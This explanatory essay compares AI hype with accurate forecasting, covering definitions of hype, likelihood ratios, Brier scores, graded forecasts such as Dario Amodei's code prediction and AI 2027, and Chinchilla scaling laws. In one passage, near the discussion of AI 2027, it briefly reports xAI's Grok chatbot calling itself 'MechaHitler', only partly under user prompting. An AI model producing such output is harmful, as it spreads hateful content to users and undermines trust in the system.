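# Criteria for telling AI hype from accurate anticipation of progress

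## What hype is, what accurate anticipation is, and how a marker can be tested

Hype about artificial intelligence (AI) is promotional exaggeration of what the technology does or will soon do, relative to the evidence available at the time. Accurate anticipation is a claim about future progress that had good support when it was made and later proved correct. The two can look much alike when the claim is made. Several writers have proposed markers, which are observable features of a claim or of the person making it that should indicate whether the claim is hype, but whether a given marker works is an empirical question.

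In February 2021 the New York Times told its readers that chatbots, though clumsy, "will eventually become truly conversational", would learn people's habits and would even develop personalities of their own. The prediction had no date. On 30 September 2022 the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan published *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, which used it as an example of claims about future progress that come without evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and by 6 December Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI hype*, a section of their newsletter, were calling it a "bullshit generator" that could still be "amazingly useful". Their criticism of the article was fair, since the reporter had given no grounds for the prediction, but the prediction was right, at least about conversation.

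### Definitions of hype

*Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an essay in the political magazine Liberal Currents, gives the simplest definition of hype: a promise that an AI tool can do, or will soon do, something it can't or won't. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses a similar phrase from the philosopher Adriana Placani, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". This definition works for claims about a product on sale today, because somebody can try the product. But nobody can use it to judge a claim about the future until that future arrives, and by then investors have invested and students have chosen their degrees.

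Defining hype by the evidence for a claim avoids having to wait and see whether the claim comes true. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, counts as hype any claim about an AI system's performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. By empirical support, she means well-designed and reproducible research, results that hold beyond the original experiment, and exact wording. In one of her examples, a researcher whose model does well on a multiple-choice benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) should report the score rather than announce that the model understands language. This rule is good for results but harsh for forecasts, since nobody can run a reproducible experiment on a system that doesn't exist yet, and very little about future AI can be proved from statistical theory.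 Taken literally, the definition would classify nearly every forecast as hype, including the good ones.

*Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, by the philosopher Intemann (2022), defines hype as exaggerating the benefits of some piece of science, or the evidence for them, in a way that undermines the goals of science communication in its context. Exaggeration alone can't be the fault, because every general conclusion goes somewhat beyond its data. The goals include accuracy, understandability, trust, enthusiasm and "predictive relevancy", which means giving people information that helps them foresee what they need to. Hype happens when a communicator sacrifices too much of the other goals for enthusiasm. Intemann describes a 2016 Washington Post story about a stem cell treatment for stroke, with a headline about "stunned" researchers. The article explained that the trial had eighteen patients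 and tested only safety, but the story as a whole suggested that the treatment worked. Leaving out a relevant fact can have the same effect.

This account involves two value judgements. One is about which goals matter most to the audience. Experts reading a grant application, for example, can discount its promises in a way that patients reading a press release can't. The other is about how much evidence is enough, given how harmful it would be to be wrong. Intemann accepts that identical words may therefore be hype in one setting and acceptable in another. That seems realistic, but it makes hype hard to measure, because two careful people may classify the same sentence differently without either misreading it.

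She uses "hype" only for optimistic exaggeration and calls the exaggeration of risks or uncertainties alarmism. Her example is Patricia Hunt, a biologist who found that a chemical leaching from plastic cages and water bottles damaged the eggs of laboratory mice. Hunt warned the public about baby bottles when the evidence was still limited, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann thinks the warning was defensible because a lower standard of proof may be reasonable when the health of infants is at stake. Warnings about AI raise the same issue, as do sceptics' exaggerated claims about what the systems can't do. Exaggerating a danger or a limitation can mislead a listener as badly as a sales pitch, and calls for the same tests.

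Sociologists of technology mostly study the effects of promises rather than whether they are true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, recommend studying how people use an imagined future to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty now, instead of trying to predict the future. Their main case is xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, give a small example from the Associated Press, where staff found it easier to justify a project and get resources for it once they had framed it as an AI project. They also describe the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", a curve in which inflated expectations give way to disillusionment and then to steady productive use, and add that some technologies never reach the later stages. The curve alone therefore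 can't be used to predict which technologies will recover.

The sociology has two implications for judging claims. First, promotion can help bring about what it promises. Hype drives investment and, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), "sometimes leads to breakthroughs but often does not", so a boast that raises money for computers and staff becomes somewhat more likely to come true. Second, memory is unreliable. Brown and Michael note that people commonly redefine earlier expectations to fit how things turned out, which is a reason to keep a claim's original wording and date.

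### Promotional and accurate are separate questions

People who dismiss a claim as hype usually mean that it is both promotional and wrong. Some claims are both, but others are only promotional, only wrong, or neither.

| | Events bore it out | Events went against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | The New York Times, 2021: chatbots will become truly conversational | Elon Musk, 2015: self-driving is almost a solved problem |
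| **Sober** | Rodney Brooks, 2017: people overrate the short-term impact of new technologies | Savannah Thais, 2024: safe, reliable self-driving cars lie beyond the immediate horizon |

Predictions about self-driving cars have been wrong in both directions. Thais quotes Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who declared in 2017 that the industry could already realise the vision of self-driving cars. She calls autonomous driving perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology, and she was right about those two claims. But she underestimated what the technology could soon do. Morris (2026), in *VET*, reports that services such as Waymo now run robotaxis in select cities with a better safety record than human drivers, but that large-scale rollout has been much slower than people first predicted. Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was right about the slow rollout. Many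 other careful forecasts of AI progress since 2022 have also been too low.

A claim in the left-hand column counts as accurate anticipation only if it also had good support at the time. The New York Times sentence came true without that support. It also contained the word "eventually", so it set no deadline for chatbots to improve.

Morris's framework shows how easily we can prejudge a view's accuracy by labelling it. She sorts public talk about AI by whether the speaker thinks AI is good or bad, how capable they think it is, and how fast they expect it to advance. Hype is the view that AI is good, strong and moving quickly; Doom is the view that it is bad, strong and moving quickly; Denial holds that it is bad, weak and slow; and Normalcy expects moderate capability and gradual change. She criticises all four by example. Against Normalcy, she cites AI solutions to longstanding problems in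 mathematics, and the AI company Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model after the model found many critical security flaws. The scheme is useful for identifying a speaker's position, but it puts everyone who expects fast and beneficial progress under Hype, however good their evidence is.

Some critics would drop the word "hype" altogether. An essay in Liberal Currents argues that calling AI hype turns political and economic questions into a technical one about whether the tools work. It cites the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to find foreigners whose visas the government might cancel over what they have said. If the purpose is to frighten people into silence, the essay argues, false matches serve it too. It adds that employers can hold pay down by threatening to replace staff with software, whether or not the software could do their jobs, and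 that cheap, mediocre output can take over a market, as fast fashion did. On this view, exaggerated marketing is mainly a problem for investors, and exposing it does little for anyone else.

The essay grants that pushing back against false claims "is and remains important", and its argument about wages depends on the kind of facts in dispute. Cheap AI work can undercut a paralegal only if it reaches some minimum quality. The claim that it will depress wages is a forecast, which can be tested in the same way as a chief executive's, and a paralegal wondering whether to retrain has a strong interest in the result. The objection does hold against anyone who treats a verdict on accuracy as a verdict on AI, because an accurate claim can describe something harmful.

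### The published checklists

*How to spot AI hype* (2021), a guide from AIhub, a website that covers AI research, gives ten tips. It advises readers to be wary of absolute or emotive language, descriptions that give machines human feelings, vague claims, claims without limits and sources with something to sell, and to look up the original paper if in doubt. One example is a headline about a "terrifying future" for workers, so the guide covers alarmism as well as promotion.

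Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist of eighteen pitfalls covers four kinds of fault: misleading comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated or untestable claims, uncritical use of self-interested sources, and failure to mention limitations. They introduced it in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, after going through more than 50 articles from five outlets (the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat) and writing down the faults that kept recurring. They counted 19 problems in a single New York Times feature about Bakpax, a product for grading schoolwork that shut down in 2022.

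Kotliar's *Can't stop the hype* (2025) offers a method for researchers who study AI and the talk around it. It distinguishes five types of AI hype, under the acronym STATE, and gives six heuristics for identifying and exploring them.

Neither AIhub nor Kapoor and Narayanan report checking whether claims with the suspicious features came true less often than claims without them. Bakpax fits the idea that they do, but the sentence about chatbots, from the same checklist, counts against it. The pitfalls are a standard for journalists, and a reporter who predicts the future without giving reasons has let readers down even if the prediction comes true. Deciding which predictions to believe is a different use of the list, and the list needs to be tested for that use.

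### How to test a marker

Testing a marker requires past claims with known outcomes, including both successes and failures. One person records which claims carry the marker, preferably without knowing how they turned out. Another judges which claims were accurate, counting forecasts that were far too low as misses, as well as those that were far too high. The two sets of judgments give a likelihood ratio, which is the share of accurate claims that carry the marker divided by the share of inaccurate claims that carry it.

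In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, 30 proved accurate and 70 did not. The marker appears in 18 of the accurate claims (60%) and 21 of the inaccurate ones (30%).

| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Marker absent | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 30%, or 2, meaning the marker is twice as common among accurate claims as among inaccurate ones. Of the 39 claims with the marker, 18 (46%) were accurate, compared with 12 of the 61 without it (20%). Across the whole collection, 30% of claims were accurate, so the marker's presence raises the chance that a claim is accurate and its absence lowers it. A ratio of 2 is respectable for a marker, but a claim that has this one is still more likely to be wrong than right.

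The same answer comes from a short rule, which saves drawing up the table each time:

odds after seeing the marker = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the starting odds are 30 to 70. Doubling the first number gives 60 to 70, which is a 46% chance (60 out of 130) that the claim is accurate. A marker with a ratio of 1 is useless because it leaves the odds unchanged, and one with a ratio below 1 is a warning sign. If promotional wording turned up in 30% of the accurate claims and 60% of the inaccurate ones, its ratio would be one half, and a claim with such wording would have an 18% chance of being accurate.

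The 30% at the start is the base rate, the share of accurate claims in the whole collection, and the result depends heavily on it. If the likelihood ratio is still 2 but only 10 claims in 100 are accurate, a claim with the marker has an 18% chance of being accurate. If 60 in 100 are accurate, it has a 75% chance. Two people can therefore agree on a marker's likelihood ratio and still disagree about how likely a particular claim is to be accurate, because they assume different base rates.

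The right base rate of success for claims about AI is uncertain. The Expectations Network, an academic group that has studied technological promises since 2002, observes that early hypes are often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes", which supports a low base rate for bold promises about a young field. But promises from a product launch and forecasts from a prediction tournament are different populations, and the rate can shift as a field speeds up or slows down. Someone who based their rate for bold AI claims on self-driving cars in 2017 would have started too low for chatbots in 2022.

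The table also shows why a famous failure proves so little. It contains 21 inaccurate claims that carry the favourable marker. A hostile writer could cite only those 21 and convince readers that the marker is worthless, while an enthusiast could do the opposite with the 18 accurate claims that carry it. Musk's 2015 remark shows that a confident executive can be badly wrong. To learn whether executives' confidence is a bad sign, one would also need to count the confident executives who were right and compare the rates among everyone else. Anecdotes come from one cell of the table, but calculating the likelihood ratio requires all four. Even then, a modest collection of claims is not quite enough. With 100 claims split as above, the usual 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to 3.2, so the marker could be nearly useless or rather good.

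Researchers have measured one marker, promotional wording, on a large scale, though against outcomes other than the accuracy of predictions. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted uses of 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of science, and some 3,200 applications to two US government funders. In the Novo Nordisk sample, each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, after allowing for the applicant's record and other features of the proposal. The more promotional proposals also combined earlier work in more unusual ways, a standard measure of novelty, and the funded ones led to papers in higher-impact journals.

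That result counts against the common assumption that salesmanship signals a lack of substance, but it doesn't refute it. Peng and colleagues did not check whether the projects delivered what their applications had promised, and journal prestige doesn't show that they did. Grant applicants also write for expert reviewers, a setting in which Intemann thinks some exaggeration may be harmless. The work does show that tone can be measured, and that researchers could run the same count on AI forecasts with accuracy as the outcome.

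Forecasts that come as probabilities can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 46% chance, about 46% of them happen. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, and good calibration is only part of that record. Someone who gave every claim in the invented collection a 30% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a listener decide which ones to believe.

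## Whether a claim is specific, dated and checkable

People can score a forecast only if they agree on whether the event happened. Many bold claims about AI can't be scored because the speaker doesn't say which system will do what, how well or by when. To turn such a claim into a forecast, the speaker has to name the system, the task, the threshold for success, the date, the source for judging the outcome and the probability. Forecasters call the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true its resolution criteria.

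### Amodei's prediction about code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In programming, he said, "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90 per cent of the code, and "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and judge whether its design was secure.

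"I think we'll be there" is a stronger prediction than "we may be", which allows for almost any outcome. Business Insider nevertheless opened its story with the weaker one, according to the technology blog Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). The 90% prediction has a number and a deadline, which makes it more checkable than most, but it still leaves several details unspecified.

| | What Amodei said | One checkable version |
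|---|---|---|
| System | "AI" | Any AI model, including Anthropic's own |
| Task | Writing "the code" | Writing the lines that Anthropic merges into its codebase |
| Threshold | 90% | At least 90% of those lines over a full month |
| Date | Three to six months | The month ending 10 September 2025 |
| Source | None | A figure from Anthropic, with its counting method |
| Probability | "I think" | About 65% |

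Most of the later argument has been about the second row. "The code" seems to mean everybody's code, but Amodei introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which some listeners took to mean Anthropic's own. A little over seven months later, the AI safety group Redwood Research used the reading more favorable to him and judged the prediction on Anthropic alone. Redwood's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates, partly from private conversations with staff, that AI was writing about 50% of merged lines, meaning lines accepted into a codebase that other employees might use or the company might deploy. On a minority of teams the share was around 90%. Across the company, it was closer to 90% than to 50% if all code that was at all useful is counted, including scripts run once and thrown away.

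Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was the case on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported only the first answer.

Anthropic has since published a measured figure. *When AI builds itself* puts the share of the company's merged code written by its model Claude at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, the company's leaders reach "90% or more" by including scripts and experimental code, and the 80% figure is conservative because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remainder includes code that no human typed either. Four months earlier, Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding tool, had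 put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026), so either he was counting something else or his figure was too high.

Measured by merged code at Anthropic, the prediction failed at its deadline, and fourteen months after he made it the company was still reporting more than 80% rather than a clear 90%. But the share had risen from a few per cent in a little over a year, which is close to what he described, though slower.

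Sceptics' forecasts need the same treatment. That same week IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed with Amodei and said the share of code written by AI would be "more like 20-30%", as Fortune (2025) reported. He gave no date, and his range was roughly the existing share, so as a prediction about the next few years it amounted to saying that little would change. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of code on GitHub that put AI-assisted coding in the United States at nearly 30% in late 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* cites Google's figure of more than 25% from about the same time, and an estimate of 20 to 30% that Microsoft's chief executive gave the following April.

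If "the code" means everyone's, the verdict depends on which count one trusts. Reock (2026), in *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code they believed AI had written. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked over 15,000 professionals in *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) what share of the past month's code came entirely from AI agents (systems that carry out a task on their own after an instruction). GitHub counts pull requests (proposed changes to a project) whose first draft came from an agent it could detect; Rojas (2026) gives the numbers in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) has the strictest count. It covers 5,682 repositories behind widely used open-source software and includes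 only commits (saved changes) that somebody had openly marked as AI work. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives a figure for a second large company.

| Code counted | AI's share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines at Anthropic | About 50% | Autumn 2025 | Redwood Research |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | More than 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| New code at Google | 75% | April 2026 | EconoTimes |
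| Merged code at 500+ organisations, by developers' own estimate | 27.4% | Early 2026 | Reock |
| Professionals' code written wholly by agents, by their own estimate | About 47% | May–July 2026 | JetBrains |
| Pull requests on GitHub that an agent started | More than 40% | September 2026 | Rojas |
| Openly marked commits in critical open-source packages | 5.32% | July 2026 | *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* |

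None of these counts reaches 90% for the industry, even a year after the deadline, but some of them could be too low. The last two rows are minimums because they leave out AI use that nobody declared or detected. The two surveys average over developers, so someone who produces ten times as many lines with an agent counts no more than a colleague who types everything by hand. The AI-written share of all lines could therefore be well above 47%.

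Commentators who counted AI-written code differently reached different verdicts on the same prediction. ITPro's headline says it was nowhere near coming true. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, which gave the prediction an F and estimated that AI wrote 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. Daring Fireball set a reminder to revisit the claim after a year, expecting to laugh at it, but then decided that 90% of lines might well be right and that Amodei's fault was oversimplifying. A sentence or two in March 2025 on how to judge the prediction would have settled most of this in advance.

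### Putting a price on confidence

The last row of the first table also needed filling in by somebody else. Redwood Research took "three to six months" to mean that Amodei's middle estimate was about four and a half months, and from that inferred roughly a 65% chance of success within six. With a probability, a forecast can get a Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

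Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81, Amodei's inferred forecast of 0.65 scores 0.42, and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.36. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

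Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. The bolder forecaster therefore does better by 0.15 when right and worse by 0.45 when wrong, and comes out ahead only if such events happen more than three times in four. Someone who believes the chance is 60% can expect an average score of 0.24 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.33 by saying 90% for effect.

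A critic at Redwood Research used a related measure and estimated winning "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. A one-bit win means the critic gave twice the probability that Amodei did to what happened. If Amodei's words left a 35% chance of missing the six-month mark, the critic must have put that chance a little above 70%. This is a real difference, but a single miss is weak evidence about anyone, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 65% will be wrong about one time in three.

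### Words that can't fail

Amodei made a larger forecast the same evening. He said that within two, three or "maybe four" years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work that people do on a computer. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 per cent. This forecast has a date range and a probability, which is more than most executives offer, but no threshold for judging whether it came true. If a model in 2028 proves important theorems but can't be trusted with a company's travel bookings, supporters could reasonably argue that the forecast was right, and critics that it was wrong.

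"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has the same weakness. It usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work, but there is no agreement on which work, which people or how reliably. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* uses AGI as its central example of "deep hype", meaning long-sustained over-promising about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Customers can't try AGI out, and a promise of it with no date can't be shown to have failed. Its backers can count each new model as progress towards AGI, and can take a disappointing one to mean only that AGI is further off.

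A speaker can also keep a prediction's date fixed while changing what the prediction means. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* describes terms with a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one, which let a speaker get the effect of the broad sense and retreat to the narrow one when challenged. "AI is writing the code" works this way whether or not anyone intends it, since it can mean narrowly that a model produces the lines or broadly that it does the programmer's job. Amodei complained in September 2025 that people thought his prediction had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He had a point, since he had said in March that programmers would still be needed, but the prediction made news because of the broad reading.

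The margin of error around a date also matters. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a trend over a decade, but it would excuse almost any miss on a prediction with a six-month deadline.

### Two records that forecasters graded themselves

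Some forecasters make checkable claims and publish the results. The longest record covered here is in the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field by the venture capital firm Air Street Capital. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partials get half credit.

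Most of the misses were errors of timing. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This counted as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The 2023 edition predicted a training run costing more than $1 billion, which also happened too late to count. Other misses identified the right trend but named the wrong company. Some misses were not too early, including the one the report calls its worst in recent years, a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

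The report argues that it is unfair to compare its success rate, near one half, with a coin toss, because most of its predictions were of things that rarely happen in any given year. Predicting that no unusual merger will take place would score well without being informative. However, the predictions don't include probabilities, so readers can't compute Brier scores or tell which ones the authors considered long shots.

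It also leaves room for judgement. A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but missed a stated condition. The hit rate is 48% if partials count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. For the ten predictions made in 2025, which include two hits and five partials, it is 20% or 70%. The authors warn readers to treat partials with suspicion and publish a reason for each verdict, so outsiders can regrade them.

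AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, was harder to grade. It describes how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence in the course of 2027. A story of that length is bound to be wrong somewhere, so *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, compares the pace of events with the scenario's. It gives each measure a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how this works. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, so growth that took about two months in the scenario took about six in reality, a pace of roughly one third.

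OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, exceeding the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Overall, the project estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario placed its explosive phase about 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, that becomes about 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), or late 2027.

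The 65% depends on several choices. The project averaged its results by category. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, largely because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The larger problem is which forecast to use for time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the trend was running at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph published in 2025, which contained an error. A forecaster who may choose between the published prediction and the intended one has considerable freedom in scoring the forecast.

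In August 2026 the same forecasters revised the estimate to 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. That doesn't necessarily mean progress had sped up, because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They had also missed badly on public attention to AI, as measured by a survey question, and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. Perhaps they should have, but people seldom question the measures on which they did well.

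Self-grading still has some value. In February the project chose the aggregation that made its scenario look worse, and it published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction. It also acknowledged doubtful cases. In the scenario, AI systems no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prompt them. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", only partly because users prompted it, and the project listed this as a possible counterexample without settling the question. An independent grader would also have found the case hard to judge, but would have had less reason to favor a particular answer.

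### Where precision misleads

A specific claim is easier to check, but it isn't necessarily accurate. Promoters also name dates, because a deadline attracts attention when they announce it and has no downside for them until it passes. Some then name another. Amodei's prediction about code had a number and a deadline, and he heads a company that sells a coding tool. The State of AI Report's predictions were deliberately specific, and about half of them fell short.

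Adding detail can make a forecast less likely to be right. Suppose a forecast has five parts, each with an 80% chance of coming true. If the parts are independent, the chance that all five come true is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed that of the least likely part. People often judge the detailed forecast more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, because a story with a named company and a sequence of events sounds well informed. Several of the State of AI Report's predictions got the trend right but missed because they also named who would lead it. Because a story with many parts is unlikely to come true in full, a pace multiplier suits AI 2027 better than a single verdict of true or false.

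A question can also look exact without measuring what people think it measures. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel on AI, LEAP, descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The first report of the results said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the experts had predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

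A share of votes is different from a probability, just as forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of victory. One expert might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will call it rapid, and otherwise expect none to. Both would reasonably answer 23%, although the first sees almost no chance that the panel will conclude progress was rapid.

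Critics pointed this out, and in December 2025 the institute reworded the report to say what the experts had predicted about the panel. One of the report's authors defended asking people to predict a later panel's judgement, because it lets the institute reward accuracy on questions that have no objective answer, and added that most of the survey used conventional questions. That is a fair reason, but the scenarios were also open to very different readings. The slow-progress scenario included AI that could handle about half of freelance software jobs of roughly eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee in some homes. One critic thought this was close to AGI, while some respondents believed that AI had already reached it. The experts therefore gave exact percentages without all having the same idea of slow progress.

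The likelihood ratio of specificity is hard to measure because the vaguest claims are never judged accurate or inaccurate. A listener who scores only checkable claims will record errors for people like Amodei and none for people who say that AI will change everything one day. Redwood Research feared that its own verdict might discourage executives from making specific predictions at all, and it promised to go out of its way to praise those who made them.

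## How measured trends are turned into forecasts

A date and a threshold make a forecast checkable, but they are not evidence that it is right. For AI, the evidence is often a measured trend that the forecaster extends into the future, a method called trend extrapolation. It had an early success in chess. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. The line reached the level of world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat him.

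Chess was an easy case because a chess rating measures winning at chess, which was what Russell and Norvig wanted to forecast. Nobody has a comparable rating for doing a lawyer's job. Forecasts about jobs like that usually assume that more computation lowers a model's prediction error, that lower error raises its benchmark scores, and that higher scores mean it can do more useful work. The evidence gets weaker with each step. The growth in computation is fairly well established. The amount used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND.

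### From computation to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the model's size and the amounts of data and computation used to train it.

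The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

| Symbol | Meaning | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| L | The model's loss at the end of training | Calculated |
| E | The loss of a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict text | 1.69 |
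| N | The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model | Chosen by the developer |
| D | The number of tokens in the training data | Chosen by the developer |
| A and a | The penalty for a limited model, and how fast it shrinks as the model grows | 406.4 and 0.34 |
| B and b | The penalty for limited data, and how fast it shrinks as the data grow | 410.7 and 0.28 |

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty for limited size is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34, or about 0.083. The penalty for limited data is about 0.163. Adding the 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94, so the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

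Hoffmann and colleagues then built that model and called it Chinchilla. They trained it with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, as they had expected from their analysis. Until then, developers had followed a scaling law published in 2020 by Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended putting most of any extra computation into larger models. Both groups had fitted smooth curves to real measurements, but they gave different advice.

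The formula also implies diminishing returns. Multiplying both the parameters and the data by ten takes about a hundred times the computation, or roughly three years of growth at the recent rate, but lowers the loss only from 1.94 to 1.81.

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original paper's graphs, and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the team had rounded one exponent too coarsely in the paper. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow, since they would have required some 600,000 training runs. With the corrected constants, the formula gives the same model a loss of 1.97 instead of 1.94.

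The correction is trivial for a model of Chinchilla's size, but it matters more for forecasts because it raises the floor E, the lowest possible loss, from 1.69 to 1.82. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor with the original constants, but only 0.16 above it with the corrected ones. Two curves that give nearly the same loss for existing models can therefore give quite different estimates of how much improvement is left.

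The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on a different collection of web pages and got a floor of about 1.87. A close fit doesn't guarantee good extrapolation either. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes Hoffmann's full dataset well, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted runs and the predicted runs widens.

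Developers can predict loss more accurately when they change only the scale of training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. The fitted curve used total computation as its only input and included a floor like Hoffmann's E. The final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI chose which predictions to report, so a reader can't tell how often the method failed. Even so, the relationship between computation and loss has held up in tests that could have disproved it, at least when a developer scales up a training recipe without changing it.

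### From prediction error to benchmark scores

Buyers care about a model's abilities rather than its loss, and forecasting abilities takes a further step. OpenAI also attempted this for GPT-4, using models with at most a thousandth of its computation to predict its pass rate on most of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

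David Owen of the research group Epoch AI measured the usual size of such errors in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Using results from eleven families of models, he tested how well the smaller models' scores predicted those of models with ten times the computation. For the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning tasks, the typical error was 6 percentage points. For individual tasks it was 18 points, which can separate a barely usable model from a good one. A forecast that models will improve on a broad mix of tests therefore has much better support than a forecast that they will master a particular skill. These errors are for a tenfold increase in computation, which is less than two years of growth.

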